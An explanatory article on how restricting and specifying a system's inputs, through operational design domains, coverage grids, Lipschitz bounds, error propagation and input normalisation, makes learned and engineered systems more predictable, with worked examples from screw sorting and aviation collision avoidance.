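# Reducing input variability to lower uncertainty in learned and engineered systems

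## How narrower inputs make behaviour more predictable

Input restriction means limiting what a system has to handle so that its builders can predict more of what it will do. Engineers did this long before machine learning, for example by running motors within their rated temperature and feeding circuits from regulated supplies. The practice also applies to learned systems, such as neural networks, whose behaviour comes from training on examples rather than from rules a programmer wrote. It arguably matters more there, because nobody can tell from inspecting a trained network what it will do with an unfamiliar input.

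A factory machine that sorts screws by type might photograph them from a fixed height on a grey conveyor belt, under a lamp in a closed hood that keeps the light constant. On a building site, the same camera and software would have to identify screws lying in mud, half in shadow, at any distance from the lens. The factory's test results would be little help in predicting how often the software would be wrong there.

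Efe and Temizel (2026), in *Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies*, measured how much a change of this sort can reduce a detector's performance. They took detectors that look for missing, extra or wrongly combined parts in product photographs, then darkened or zoomed out a random selection of the test images without changing the products shown. Two of the strongest detectors had large drops in AUROC, with CSAD falling from 97.7% to 68.1% and SALAD from 96.4% to 62.3%. AUROC is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen faulty product a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen good one, so random guessing would score 50%. Efe and Temizel think the likely cause is that these detectors compare each photograph with normal ones taken under one lighting and from one camera position, so a darker picture of a good product looks abnormal.

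Those changes were synthetic, and the two researchers make no claim about real ones. Results with real lighting are mixed. *Reproducing INP-Former* (2026) reports a recent detector's scores on MVTec AD 2, a set of product photographs taken under several lighting conditions. Overexposure moved the scores by about a point or less. Under another condition, one version of the model lost 1.72 points of AUROC and 9.26 points on a score for locating the defect, while a second version lost 5.07 and 4.28. These figures are noisy because each rests on only 4 to 12 normal images. *SuperAD* (2025) cites a much larger drop on the same dataset, 51.1% in the locating score, for an older detector called MSFlow under mixed lighting. When *Visual Prompting Meets Feature Reconstruction-Based Anomaly Detection with Dual-Teacher Supervision* (2026) replaced the plain backgrounds of a standard benchmark with random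 textures, popular detectors lost between 1.7 and 16 points.

So how much performance drops depends heavily on the detector. Efe and Temizel also built a detector that lost only 0.7 of a point when they darkened and zoomed the images, although its training included neither change. Building a more robust system is therefore a viable alternative to narrowing the inputs. But a factory that keeps its lamp and camera fixed doesn't need to know how well its detector handles such changes.

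### Domain, distribution and two kinds of uncertainty

A system's *input domain* is the set of inputs it must handle, and its *input distribution* is how often each of them occurs in use. (Engineers usually record the domain in an operational design domain, which states the conditions under which the system should work safely.) For the screw sorter, the domain contains every photograph the factory camera could take of a permitted screw. In the distribution, a tenth of the photographs might show brass screws.

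*Distribution shift* is a difference between the inputs used in training or testing and those received in use. Moving to the building site causes a shift by adding photographs from outside the domain. A large order for brass screws also causes one, even though it adds no new kind of photograph. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that systems used in many settings, such as large language models, are very likely to encounter situations unlike those in their training and testing.

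*Epistemic uncertainty* comes from a lack of knowledge that more evidence can reduce. If nobody has tried the sorter on galvanised screws, testing a few hundred will show how it treats them. *Aleatoric uncertainty* comes from variation in the world or the data, and it remains even with more evidence about the same inputs. For example, two screws that differ only in length look the same from directly above, however many photographs the camera takes. Restricting the inputs can help with both kinds. If galvanised screws are excluded, it no longer matters how the sorter would treat them, and a hood over the lamp removes some of the variation in lighting.

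Whether uncertainty is aleatoric or epistemic depends on the set-up. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) explains that adding measurements can turn aleatoric uncertainty into epistemic uncertainty. For example, a second camera at the side makes the screws' lengths visible, and the system then has to learn how to use the new view. *Position* (2025) describes schools of thought that disagree about how to classify errors caused by a badly chosen type of model. For someone applying the method, knowing which evidence would help matters more than the label.

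*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) makes this precise with a small example of two regions, indoors and outdoors. A hidden coin flip fixes the correct answer outdoors but has no effect indoors. All the training data come from indoors. The uncertainty about the outdoor answer stays at exactly one bit, the same as for a fair coin flip, however many indoor examples are added, but a single outdoor example removes all of it.

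Young also considers the case where a few examples come from the second region. If one example in 10,000 is from outdoors, at least a quarter of the original uncertainty remains after 5,000 examples. A large dataset of ordinary inputs therefore gives little assurance about rare ones. The builder can deliberately sample the rare region or exclude it.

### Output variance

The oldest of the numerical arguments for restriction comes from measurement science. Ku (1966), in *Notes on the Use of Propagation of Error Formulas*, describes an engineer who has ordered a large lot of resistors. A property W of the engineer's circuit depends on the resistance X through some smooth function, W = F(X), and no two resistors are quite alike. Near the average resistance, F is almost a straight line. A resistor that lies d ohms from the average therefore shifts W by about d times the slope of the line. Variance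 is the average squared deviation, so the slope enters squared:

Var(W) ≈ (dF/dX)² × Var(X)

with the slope dF/dX taken at the average value of X.

Suppose a circuit puts 10 volts across each of a batch of resistors that average 100 ohms. The current is about 100 milliamperes, and it falls by about 1 milliampere for each extra ohm. If the resistors have a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of 6 ohms, the current has a standard deviation of about 6 milliamperes and a variance of about 36. If the resistors' standard deviation is 3 ohms instead, the current's is about 3 milliamperes and its variance is about 9. Halving the input's standard deviation therefore halves the output's standard deviation but cuts its variance to a quarter. This difference matters when a supplier quotes variances.

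When a system has several independent inputs, each adds its squared slope times its variance to the output's variance. NIST, the US standards institute, calls this the law of propagation of uncertainty and calls the slopes sensitivity coefficients. The sum shows which inputs are most worth narrowing. If one input contributes 9 units of variance and another contributes 1, halving the first input's standard deviation reduces the total from 10 to 3.25. Halving the second's reduces it only to 9.25, which probably isn't worth the effort.

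Inputs that vary together need more care, because Ku's full formula has an extra term for each such pair. For example, if a gauge reports the difference between two sensors that drift by the same amount as the room warms up, the drifts cancel. If one sensor is then held at a constant temperature, the other's drift appears in full, so narrowing an input makes the output more variable.

The formula treats F as a straight line over the range in question. Ku requires the standard deviations to be small compared with the averages and the function not to curve too sharply. For W = e^X with normally distributed X, the true variance is about 4.7 times the formula's figure when the standard deviation of X is 1, but only 1.5% higher when it is 0.1. Narrow inputs therefore also make the formula more accurate. For cases where it is still not accurate enough, Wang and Iyer, in *On Higher Order Corrections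 for Propagating Uncertainties*, derive a version that takes curvature into account.

### A limit on the spread of outputs

Variance describes how much outputs typically differ, but people often need to know the most they could differ. If the output changes by at most L for each unit of change in the input, any two outputs differ by at most L times the width of the input range. For example, if L = 3 and inputs lie between 10 and 12, no two outputs can differ by more than 6.

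Mathematicians call the smallest such L the *Lipschitz constant*. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) defines it over a region as the smallest L for which

‖f(z₁) − f(z₂)‖ ≤ L ‖z₁ − z₂‖

holds for every pair of inputs z₁ and z₂ in the region, where the double bars measure distance. Because the definition covers only pairs inside the region, a smaller region can have a smaller L. Narrowing the domain can then help twice, through the width and through L.

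*ExLipBaB* (Splittgerber, 2026) provides figures for this. The method works on piecewise linear networks, which divide the input space into many pieces and are linear on each. L is the steepest slope on any piece. A smaller box of inputs touches fewer pieces, so the method has fewer to check. The table gives the results for a network with 11 inputs trained on wine-quality data. Its last column is L multiplied by the distance between opposite corners of the box.

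| Range of each input | L | Computing time | Largest possible output spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 4.23 | 365 s | 28.1 |
| −0.4 to 0.4 | 4.12 | 136 s | 10.9 |
| −0.2 to 0.2 | 3.61 | 40.4 s | 4.8 |
| −0.1 to 0.1 | 3.32 | 5.1 s | 2.2 |

Shrinking the range tenfold tightens the limit almost thirteenfold. Nearly all of that comes from the smaller width, since L falls by only about a fifth. Computing time also falls by a factor of about 70, which may determine whether anyone can calculate L at all for bigger networks.

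These are upper limits, and the actual spread may be much smaller. A correct limit can also be too loose to be useful. Splittgerber's network for predicting bicycle hire has L = 10,802, a figure that took almost 11 hours to compute. This limit allows an input change of 0.001 to move the output by nearly 11. Faster methods overestimate L, and a common layer-by-layer estimate gave 30,848 for the same network. That estimate also covers all possible inputs, so narrowing the domain tightens a limit based on it only by reducing the width of the input range, not by lowering L.

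### The number of cases

An input often consists of many numbers. A temperature controller may read five, while a small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has three brightness values per pixel, or 3,072 in all. The count of these numbers is the input's *dimension*, and the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with it. If each number can take ten values, the controller has 10⁵ possible inputs and the image has 10³⁰⁷².

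At a million tests per second, testing every possible input to the controller takes a tenth of a second. With 12 input numbers it would take about 12 days, and with 20 it would take over three million years. Each number that the designer removes or fixes cuts the number of tests by a factor of ten. Allowing each number five values instead of ten cuts the controller's tests by a factor of 32, but the image would still have about 10²¹⁴⁷ cases, so narrowing each pixel's range would not make complete testing feasible.

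Fixed conditions also reduce the number of factors that make images differ. With a hooded lamp and a bolted camera, photographs of a screw differ mainly because of five factors: which screw it is, its two position coordinates, its rotation and the lamp's brightness. Ten values for each factor again make 10⁵ cases. Outdoors, the list would also have to include weather, time of day, dirt, distance and whatever else is in view. The count of 10⁵ holds only if the five factors account for the differences.

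Digital machines once had few enough states for engineers to test them exhaustively, as Parnas (1985) recalls in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, a set of essays by a computer scientist who had just resigned from a US missile-defence panel. Later computer hardware had far too many states for this, but it consists of many copies of small circuits, each of which a maker can test completely. Software also has a vast number of states but lacks this repetition.

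When inputs vary continuously, even 10⁵ tests leave gaps between the tested points, but L limits how much the output can change across those gaps. For example, if five inputs each run from −0.1 to 0.1 and each range is divided into ten equal steps, testing every combination of step centres leaves no input further than about 0.022 from a tested one. If L is 3.32, the output at any untested point differs from the output at its nearest tested point by at most about 0.074. Without some limit on L, the tests place no bound on the output between the tested points.

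Removing an input reduces the number of cases to test, but it also discards any information that input carried. Without its side camera, for example, the sorter would again be unable to distinguish screws of different lengths.

### Rarer inputs and excluded inputs

There are two ways to judge a system over its input domain, and restricting the inputs may improve the result under one without changing the other. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (Burton and Herd, 2023) gives formulas for both. The strict criterion requires the output to meet the stated guarantee for *every* input that meets the stated assumptions. The statistical criterion weights each permitted input by its probability and requires the guarantee to hold for a large enough share of the total probability.

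If 10 in every 1,000 screws arrive covered in oil, and a sorter gets 20% of the oily ones and 0.1% of the clean ones wrong, its overall error rate is about 0.3%. Better housekeeping that cuts the oily screws to 1 in 1,000 lowers the error rate to 0.12%. This changes the input distribution but not the worst case, because an oily screw can still arrive and the sorter can still get it wrong. To change the worst case, the factory must remove oily screws from the input domain, for instance with a washing step that no screw can bypass. Excluding an input that turns up once in a billion hardly affects the average error rate, but it may make it possible to prove a guarantee for every remaining input.

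The variance formula therefore applies to the statistical version, because variance depends on how often each input occurs. A single extreme input can widen the limit from L even if that input is rare, so this limit applies to the strict version.

Burton and Herd stress that for complex systems nobody knows the input distribution exactly, so any measured failure rate is an approximation. A simple count of failures treats all test cases as equally likely. If half the screws in the test set were oily and half were clean, the sorter would appear to fail 10% of the time, when its true failure rate is 0.3%. A test set with no oily screws would understate the failure rate.

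These restrictions do not correct wrong answers inside the domain. If the sorter mistakes every short brass screw for a steel one, it will still do so under perfect lighting, and more consistently. Ku similarly notes that a small scatter in measurements does not indicate how close their average is to the true value. But restricting the domain raises the chance of finding the mistake, because there are fewer cases to check. With 10⁵ cases, a complete test will find the misclassified brass screws in a fraction of a second, and someone can then retrain the sorter or ban brass. Burton and Herd, following a road-vehicle safety standard, describe the general aim as turning unknown triggering conditions (circumstances that expose a hidden weakness) into known ones.

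### Steep functions, memory and unmeasured inputs

The variance formula and the limit from L both assume that small changes in input produce small changes in output. Parnas regards this as the main advantage of the older engineering disciplines. When components behave continuously and stay within their operating range, engineers can use mathematics to ensure that there are "no hidden surprises". They have no such assurance with software. A program that rejects every screw longer than 50 millimetres switches from "accept" to "reject" at a single point, and no finite L can account for that jump. For such a function, the location of the input range matters as well as its width. Screws between 45 and 49 millimetres are all accepted, but screws between 49.99 and 50.01 millimetres can be accepted or rejected, even though that range is 200 times narrower.

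Memory causes a different problem, because all three results assume that the output depends only on the current input. *Safe AI* (Rueß and Burton, 2022) notes that the actions of systems such as self-driving cars usually depend on internal state as well. For example, a camera with automatic exposure brightens the picture after a run of dark screws, so the next screw looks different from how it would have looked after a run of pale ones. If the previous two inputs affect the answer, the tester has to try sequences of three, and 10⁵ cases become 10¹⁵, which would take about 32 years at a million tests per second. The designer can switch off the automatic exposure, reset the system before each input, or treat the stored state as another input and restrict it too.

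Last, the calculations cover only the inputs that someone thought to include. Ku warns that a calculated uncertainty is probably smaller than the real one, because the variables in the formula rarely account for everything that affects the result. For the sorter, the missing factor might be a lamp that yellows with age or a film of dust on the lens. Rueß and Burton add that physical effects can distort sensor readings, as when lens flare alters a video image. More tests under the old lamp don't help with these omissions, for the same reason that Young's indoor examples didn't help with the outdoor answer.

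The system's own estimate of its uncertainty may not help either. This estimate is often made by training several networks and measuring how much they disagree. Young proves that under some forms of training this disagreement shrinks to zero while the real uncertainty stays the same. Several sorters trained under the new lamp could therefore all agree about a photograph taken under the yellowed lamp and all be wrong.

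## Specifying which inputs the system must handle

Each of these calculations starts from a known input domain, so someone must first write that domain down. No later test or proof will cover anything they leave out, such as the yellowing lamp.

### The operational design domain

The term *operational design domain*, or ODD, comes from driving automation. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues) traces it to J3016, SAE International's standard vocabulary for automated driving. *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?* (Ryan and McDermid, 2024) quotes the J3016 definition as the operating conditions under which a driving automation system "is specifically designed to function". These can include limits on weather, place and time of day, and the presence or absence of certain traffic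 or road features. For example, a car maker might design a feature for dry motorways in daylight. Because the ODD records what the designers intended, a system can still fail under conditions the ODD includes.

Aircraft engineers already had a similar practice of writing down an *operational domain*, the conditions in which the whole aircraft must work, and allocating parts of it to the aircraft's subsystems. Kaakai and colleagues, a group that includes engineers from Thales, NASA and Airbus, call each allocated part an ODD. A neural network's ODD can be smaller than the aircraft's domain, which keeps the network to conditions it can handle but requires another part of the system to deal with the rest. The ODD can also be larger than the domain, to leave a margin.

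### Writing the specification

An engineer can write the specification in five steps.

1. List the operating parameters, meaning every condition that could affect the output. Kaakai and colleagues group them into environmental parameters, such as air temperature or image brightness, operational parameters, such as altitude or pitch angle, and system health, such as whether the system must keep working with a failed sensor. For the screw sorter, the list might include lamp brightness, belt speed and dust on the lens.
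2. Set the permitted range of each parameter. Where frequency matters, also record how often each value occurs.
3. State which combinations can occur. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, notes that the range of one parameter may depend on the value of another. The factory might, for example, run its belt at full speed only for screws longer than 20 millimetres.
4. Map the parameters to what the sensors deliver. The sorter's network receives pixel values, so the engineer has to find out which pixel values each lamp setting produces. The record should include the camera's exposure, the units and any processing before the network.
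5. Check that the training and test data cover the resulting domain.

The first specification is rarely complete. Testing or service records may reveal a condition that nobody listed, and the engineer then has to add a parameter or change a range.

### A flight envelope

Kaakai and colleagues work through these steps for a *flight envelope*, the combinations of altitude and airspeed at which an aircraft should function. They give airspeed as a Mach number, the aircraft's speed divided by the local speed of sound. Their example is a machine-learning component for takeoff, made up of a trained network and the ordinary software that prepares the network's inputs and processes its outputs.

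The component should handle speeds from Mach 0 to 0.4 and altitudes from −1,300 to 15,000 feet. The ODD is smaller than the rectangle these ranges form on a graph. No airport has a runway at 15,000 feet, for example, so no aircraft will start its takeoff there at Mach 0. Too few takeoffs from below sea level have been recorded to train on, so the designers restrict the network to altitudes of 0 feet and above. The surrounding software must then keep lower takeoffs away from the network, perhaps by sending them to a conventional program.

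Heavy aircraft, such as cargo planes, often exceed Mach 0.4 during takeoff. If the designers meant to exclude cargo planes, the specification is correct. If they forgot them, the mistake will show up in service, when the component receives speeds of up to Mach 0.5.

Kaakai and colleagues sort data points into categories by where they lie relative to an ODD. The examples below use the network's own ODD, which starts at sea level.

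| Category | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Correct data in the interior of the ODD | Mach 0.225 at 14,000 ft |
| Edge case | Exactly one parameter is at its limit | Mach 0.1 at 0 ft |
| Feasible corner case | Several parameters are at their limits, in a combination that can occur | Mach 0.4 at 0 ft |
| Infeasible corner case | Several parameters are at their limits, in a combination that cannot occur | Mach 0 at 15,000 ft |
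| Outlier | Outside the ODD | Mach 0.4 at −1,300 ft |
| Inlier | Inside the ODD only because of a data error | Mach 0.35 at 20,000 ft, recorded as 2,000 ft |
| Novelty | Inside the ODD only because the specification lacks a parameter | Mach 0.3 at 14,000 ft, in warmer air than the training data |

The category of a point depends on which ODD the engineer uses. For example, Mach 0.4 at −1,300 feet is an outlier for the network but a feasible corner case for the component that contains it.

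Inliers and novelties are the hardest to deal with, because both pass a check that every parameter is within its range. An engineer can catch some inliers by comparing independent measurements, such as those from two kinds of altimeter. Novelties are harder to catch because a monitor cannot check a parameter that nobody listed. In the example, the specification left out air temperature. Sound travels faster in warm air, so the same airspeed gives a lower Mach number, and the network produces the response for Mach 0.225 when it should not be handling the case at all. (The numbers are illustrative, since real temperature differences change the Mach number much less.) A limit on the outputs may catch some of the resulting errors, but the main defence is to list the parameters more carefully at the design stage.

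### EASA's requirements on coverage

Under Objective CO-04 of EASA's concept paper on machine learning (Issue 02, March 2024), a company applying for approval should document how people will operate the system, its operational domain, and any limitations and assumptions. The operating scenarios should include ones where the system does not perform as expected. The company then refines the operational domain into an operational design domain (ODD) for the machine-learning component. EASA's reason is that nobody can collect sufficient and representative data without a precise description of how the system will operate.

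Another part of the paper, DM-08, concerns test data. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) quotes it as asking for "coverage of the whole ODD by the test data set", with the necessary completeness and representativeness. Data are complete if they leave no relevant part of the ODD empty, and representative if conditions occur in them about as often as in use. A test set can be representative without being complete. For example, if 1% of screws are oily in both the factory and the test set, the test set may still contain no long, oily, brass screws.

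To measure coverage, EASA suggests dividing the parameter space into *hypercubes*, the cells of a grid with one dimension for each parameter. With two parameters, the cells are rectangles on a graph. The engineer counts the examples in each cell and checks whether the model behaves stably there.

EASA does not say how small the cells should be or how many examples each one needs. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that the agency does not specify which tools or processes to use. A 2023 report by EASA and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace tried a check of this kind, but according to Stefani and colleagues, its case study covered only combinations of mission pattern and operating environment, and the coverage was judged by eye.

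Stefani and colleagues also write that EASA's guidelines "mandate" completeness. That is probably too strong, since the concept paper is guidance and its objectives are things an applicant "should" do. Issue 02 covers only systems that assist people or share tasks with them, and only models that stop learning before approval.

EASA (2026) has since consulted on Proposed Issue 03, which adds reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), symbolic AI (systems that use explicit rules or logic) and systems that operate with little or no human involvement. The agency published it on 3 June 2026 and accepted comments until 12 August. In a paper for a September conference, EASA (2026) still called it a proposed issue and suggested questions for aviation authorities to ask applicants, including where the boundaries of the operational domain lie, what the system should not be used for, and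 whether the evidence covers abnormal and edge-case conditions.

Binding rules are being developed separately. In November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, a set of draft specifications on AI trustworthiness. Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the agency was moving towards separate requirements for different areas of aviation.

### Counting the cells

Suppose an ODD has ten parameters and the engineer divides the range of each into five bins. The grid then has 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 cells. A million examples can occupy at most a million cells, so at least 89% stay empty.

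That figure assumes no two examples share a cell. If each example is equally likely to land in any cell, about 90.3% of the cells stay empty, and it would take about 163 million examples on average to fill them all. Real recordings usually fill fewer cells, because they cluster around common conditions.

If a hood and a bolted camera fix four of the ten parameters, 5⁶ = 15,625 cells remain, and a million examples would average 64 per cell.

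Larger bins also reduce the number of cells. Ten parameters with three bins each make only 59,049. But the system is no easier to predict, because each cell contains a wider range of conditions and one example is weaker evidence about the rest of its cell. A claim of 90% coverage therefore means little without the list of parameters and the bin sizes.

### Removing irrelevant combinations

Stefani and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) propose a way to reduce the number of cells before measuring coverage. The engineer first merges related parameters, such as the type and intensity of rain or snow, after checking that this hides no difference that matters for safety. The engineer then works out which parameters depend on one another, removes combinations that are impossible or harmless, and divides what is left into bins. Coverage is the share of remaining cells that contain at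 least one test scenario, and the method requires it to reach 100%. A program lists the empty cells so that the engineer can create scenarios for them.

They tried this on VerticalCAS, an experimental system that advises a pilot to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. It has five inputs, which they divided as follows:

| Input | Bins |
|---|---|
| Relative altitude, up to 1,500 ft either way | 100 |
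| Own rate of climb or descent | 32 |
| Other aircraft's rate of climb or descent | 32 |
| Time until the aircraft are closest, up to 60 s | 60 |
| Previous advice to the pilot | 9 |

This gives 55,296,000 cells. Stefani and colleagues then assumed that the other aircraft flies level and treated the previous advice as a single bin, which left 100 × 32 × 60 = 192,000 cells.

To reduce the number further, they calculated how far apart in altitude two aircraft can be and still come dangerously close. The fastest climb or descent is 3,200 feet per minute, and they count a vertical separation of less than 100 feet as dangerous. With τ seconds left, the greatest relevant altitude difference in feet is

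h_max(τ) = min(1500, 100 + (3200/60) × τ)

With ten seconds left, for example, an aircraft more than about 633 feet above or below the other cannot come within 100 feet of it in time, so the cells beyond that distance need no tests. With about 26 seconds or more left, the formula excludes no cells. A second rule removed encounters in which the aircraft are moving apart vertically. Together the two rules left 76,416 cells, 60% fewer than before.

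DLR had 1.97 million rows of data from earlier simulations, enough for about 25 per cell if spread evenly, but they occupied only 2,001 of the 76,416 cells, or 2.6%. This is unsurprising because nobody had designed those simulations for coverage, but it shows that a dataset's size is a poor guide to its coverage.

Stefani and colleagues' claim that their reduction discards no combination that matters for safety is true only under their assumptions. If the other aircraft can also climb or descend at 3,200 feet per minute, the two can approach each other twice as fast, and the altitude rule excludes nothing beyond about 13 seconds. Aircraft that are moving apart can also start to converge if one pilot changes course. The largest reduction, from 55 million cells to 192,000, came from fixing the other aircraft's motion and ignoring the previous advice. But the previous advice is an input to the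 system, so a cell can count as covered when only one of the advice's nine values has been tested.

The method can also remove combinations that are merely unlikely, if the certification authority agrees. This replaces Burton and Herd's strict criterion, under which every permitted input counts, with their statistical one. Statistical models of how parameters vary together can identify these unlikely combinations, but they do not reduce the number of cells under the strict criterion.

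Full coverage would still not show that the system works. A cell counts as covered once one scenario falls inside it, whether or not the system gave the right answer, and Stefani and colleagues call coverage necessary but not sufficient for safety. A correct answer shows only that the system works at one point in the cell, unless a Lipschitz bound extends the result to the rest.

### Deriving the domain from recorded data

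Experts sometimes cannot say in advance how operating parameters interact, especially when weather is involved. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) therefore derives the operational design domain (ODD) from recorded operating conditions. Everyone who wrote the paper also worked on the coverage method.

Their method gives each recorded condition an *affinity function*, a bell-shaped curve that equals 1 at the recording and falls towards 0 with distance. For a new condition x, the method combines its affinities α₁ to α_N to the N recordings:

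α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x))

If a condition has an affinity of 0.6 to one recording, 0.5 to another and 0 to the rest, the combined value is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. The condition belongs to the operational design domain (ODD) if this value reaches a threshold. The engineer sets the threshold by holding out some recordings and choosing what share of genuine ODD conditions the method may wrongly exclude, such as 10%.

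The width of the curves depends on the typical distance between neighbouring recordings, and isolated recordings get narrower curves. If the engineer also has examples of conditions outside the ODD, the method narrows the most influential curves until the combined affinity at each example is below a chosen limit.

A simpler option is to draw the *convex hull*, the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains all the recordings, but this also includes any gaps between them. Christensen and colleagues tested this by removing one region of conditions from a vertical collision-avoidance system's data. The convex hull wrongly accepted 54.7% of the test points in that region, while their method accepted 4.2%. After they supplied examples from the region as out-of-domain points, their method accepted 0.55%.

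A larger test used 622,110 recorded conditions from the same system and compared the derived ODD with the known one. More than 99% of the conditions that the method accepted were inside the known ODD, compared with 79% if it had accepted everything. But with the threshold set to exclude 10% of genuine recordings, the method accepted only 59% of the test points that belonged inside, and 46% for a horizontal version of the system. It missed the rest mainly because the recordings never reached large parts of the known ODD.

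The method can also be sensitive to its settings when data are sparse. In an artificial example with five parameters, the researchers measured overlap as the volume shared by the derived and true domains, divided by the volume they cover together. At a fixed threshold, the overlap was at most 0.029 with the default rule for the curves' width, but reached 0.591 with narrower curves. For this reason, they recommend calibrating the threshold on held-back recordings.

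Deriving the ODD from data also makes coverage much easier to achieve, because the domain ends roughly where the data do. But it doesn't show whether the test data cover all the conditions in which the system is meant to work, which is what EASA asks. Christensen and colleagues say that the derived ODD includes any unsafe conditions in the recordings and omits valid conditions that nobody recorded. They intend the method to support expert judgement, and it is probably most useful as a check, because a difference between the derived domain and the expert's means that either the data have a gap or the expert has made a mistake.

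### Described conditions and numerical inputs

VerticalCAS receives the same few numbers that define its ODD. People describe a camera system's conditions in words, but its network receives an array of pixel values. Even for a small image, there are far too many possible arrays to list, and nobody can tell from the words "daylight, dry road" which of them are in the domain.

Ryan and McDermid made this objection in a position paper for SAFECOMP 2024, a conference on computer safety. They argue that engineers can design a physical component for a range of temperatures and use a simple sensor to detect when the temperature falls outside that range, but a network may depend on differences that people would never think to list. Their example is an image-recognition network that labelled street art as a bus. They also cite the fatal collision in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, when an automated driving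 system repeatedly changed its classification of a pedestrian pushing a bicycle. Conditions that are hard for people, such as fog, may not be the ones that are hard for the network.

They conclude that a tighter description or more training data will "at best" close a few more gaps, and may create false confidence. They would still use a human description to design the system, but would then probe the trained network to find where it actually works. Engineers could use the gaps this reveals to choose safeguards, and would retrain the network only if a gap was serious and they had no better way to manage it.

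The paper offers no experiment or worked-out method for doing this and describes its feasibility as uncertain. Engineers would still need a human description, because they would have to translate the results back into real-world conditions before using them in a safety analysis. Retraining might then change where the network works, and engineers would have to repeat the analysis.

The strength of the objection depends on the system. It has little force for systems like VerticalCAS, although missing parameters and data errors can still cause problems. For a camera, engineers can add conditions calculated from the pixels, such as the limits on brightness, contrast and blur that Kaakai and colleagues list. These limits would exclude a very dark image but not an image of street art.

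Controlling the scene helps more because an engineer can vary each of the five factors that remain under the screw sorter's hood and record the resulting pixel values. Nobody can list all the factors for an open road, but the operational design domain (ODD) is still useful for deciding which data to collect and when the system should not operate. Even thorough tests across "daylight, dry road" support only a statistical claim about images taken in those conditions, not a guarantee for every array the camera might produce.

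## Making the inputs less variable

When a well-specified domain is still too large to test, engineers can change the equipment or software around the system so that less variation reaches it. Each change discards some information or makes the system less useful. The variation rarely disappears, because another machine, program or person usually has to deal with it.

### Ways to remove variation

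Controlling the environment removes variation at its source. A machine shop clamps each part in a fixture so that the drill always meets it at the same point. Similarly, the screw sorter's hood and bolted camera reduce variation in the images its neural network receives. An automated bus on a fixed route has to handle only the junctions on that route. These systems lose no information they need, but they are useful in fewer places. The sorter works only under its hood, and the bus can't take a passenger down a side street. Variation still has to be managed in the equipment that holds conditions steady. For example, the lamp needs a power supply that compensates for changes in the mains voltage, and someone has to replace the bulb before it yellows.

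Standardising (or normalising) inputs converts different versions of the same thing into a single form. A booking system might convert every time to Coordinated Universal Time, which discards the customer's local hour unless the system stores it separately. The screw sorter's software could divide each pixel by the photograph's average brightness. If the lamp dims by 20%, each pixel and the average both fall by 20%, so the network receives the same numbers. But the network can no longer use overall brightness, which may be the clearest difference between a black screw and a plated one in a close-up. The conversion must also work at every brightness the lamp produces. If the lamp nearly fails, the software divides by a number close to zero and magnifies the camera's noise.

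Rounding inputs to a grid reduces the number of distinct cases. Researchers have rounded a collision-avoidance network's inputs so that they could test every rounded input. But rounding also removes differences that might matter. A thermostat that rounds to the nearest degree treats 20.6 and 21.4 degrees alike. Rounding also makes some small variations larger. If the true temperature is close to 20.5 degrees, sensor noise of a few hundredths of a degree makes the rounded value jump between 20 and 21.

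Dropping an input works best when the input is irrelevant to the right answer. Dropping a relevant input adds aleatoric uncertainty. For example, a heating controller that ignores the outdoor temperature reacts to cold weather only after the room has cooled. Converting the sorter's photographs from colour to grey cuts a 32-by-32-pixel image from 3,072 numbers to 1,024, but brass and steel screws of the same shape may then look identical.

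A designer can also divide one wide task into several narrow ones. Post offices use different machines for letters and parcels, and the factory could train one network on short screws and another on long ones, each with a camera at the best distance. Each network then has fewer examples to learn from, and neither can be used in place of the other. The system that routes screws to the networks must still handle the full original range of inputs, although its decision is easier. If it misroutes 1% of screws and the networks misclassify 0.5% of the rest, about 1.5% of screws end up in the wrong bin.

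Finally, a system can reject malformed inputs. A vending machine returns coins of the wrong size or weight, and the sorter could reject any photograph showing two overlapping screws. Some rejected inputs would have been harmless, and somebody has to deal with all of them. If the sorter rejects 2% of 10,000 screws a day, a worker must sort 200 by hand, and these are probably harder than average.

### Blocking disturbances or responding to them

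The tendency of variation to turn up elsewhere has a mathematical counterpart, the law of requisite variety. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, a textbook on control in machines and living things, W. Ross Ashby (1956) compares two kinds of defence. A tortoise's shell blocks bites and blows without detecting them, whereas a fencer without armour must watch each attack and choose a suitable parry. Most input restrictions work like the shell, and an adaptive controller works like the fencer.

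Ashby uses a game to work out what the fencer's method requires. A disturbance picks a row of a table, and a regulator that can see the row picks a column. The cell where they meet gives the outcome, and the regulator tries to keep the number of different outcomes low. Suppose no outcome occurs twice in the same column, so that giving the same response to two disturbances always produces two different outcomes. In a table with three columns, each outcome can then occur at most three times. With nine rows, the regulator therefore cannot keep the number of different outcomes below 9/3 = 3.

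If V is the logarithm of the number of possibilities, this becomes

V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(responses)

The Cybernetics Society quotes Ashby's short version as "only variety can destroy variety". That leaves out the shell. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives a fuller formula, which subtracts a further term, K, for buffering:

V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(responses) − K

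An oven with 12 possible disturbances and 3 heater settings must have at least 4 outcomes. If insulation lets two disturbances lead to each outcome at a given heater setting, the minimum falls to 2. This is why Principia Cybernetica Web rejects the popular claim that a controller always needs at least as many responses as there are disturbances. A bacterium, for example, copes with a complex environment using only two actions, moving more randomly or less randomly.

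Under this law, a designer can keep an outcome constant only if something blocks or responds to each disturbance. No new device can avoid this requirement, because the law comes from counting the cells of a table. But the law gives only the minimum number of responses a controller needs, and a controller with enough responses may still choose the wrong one.

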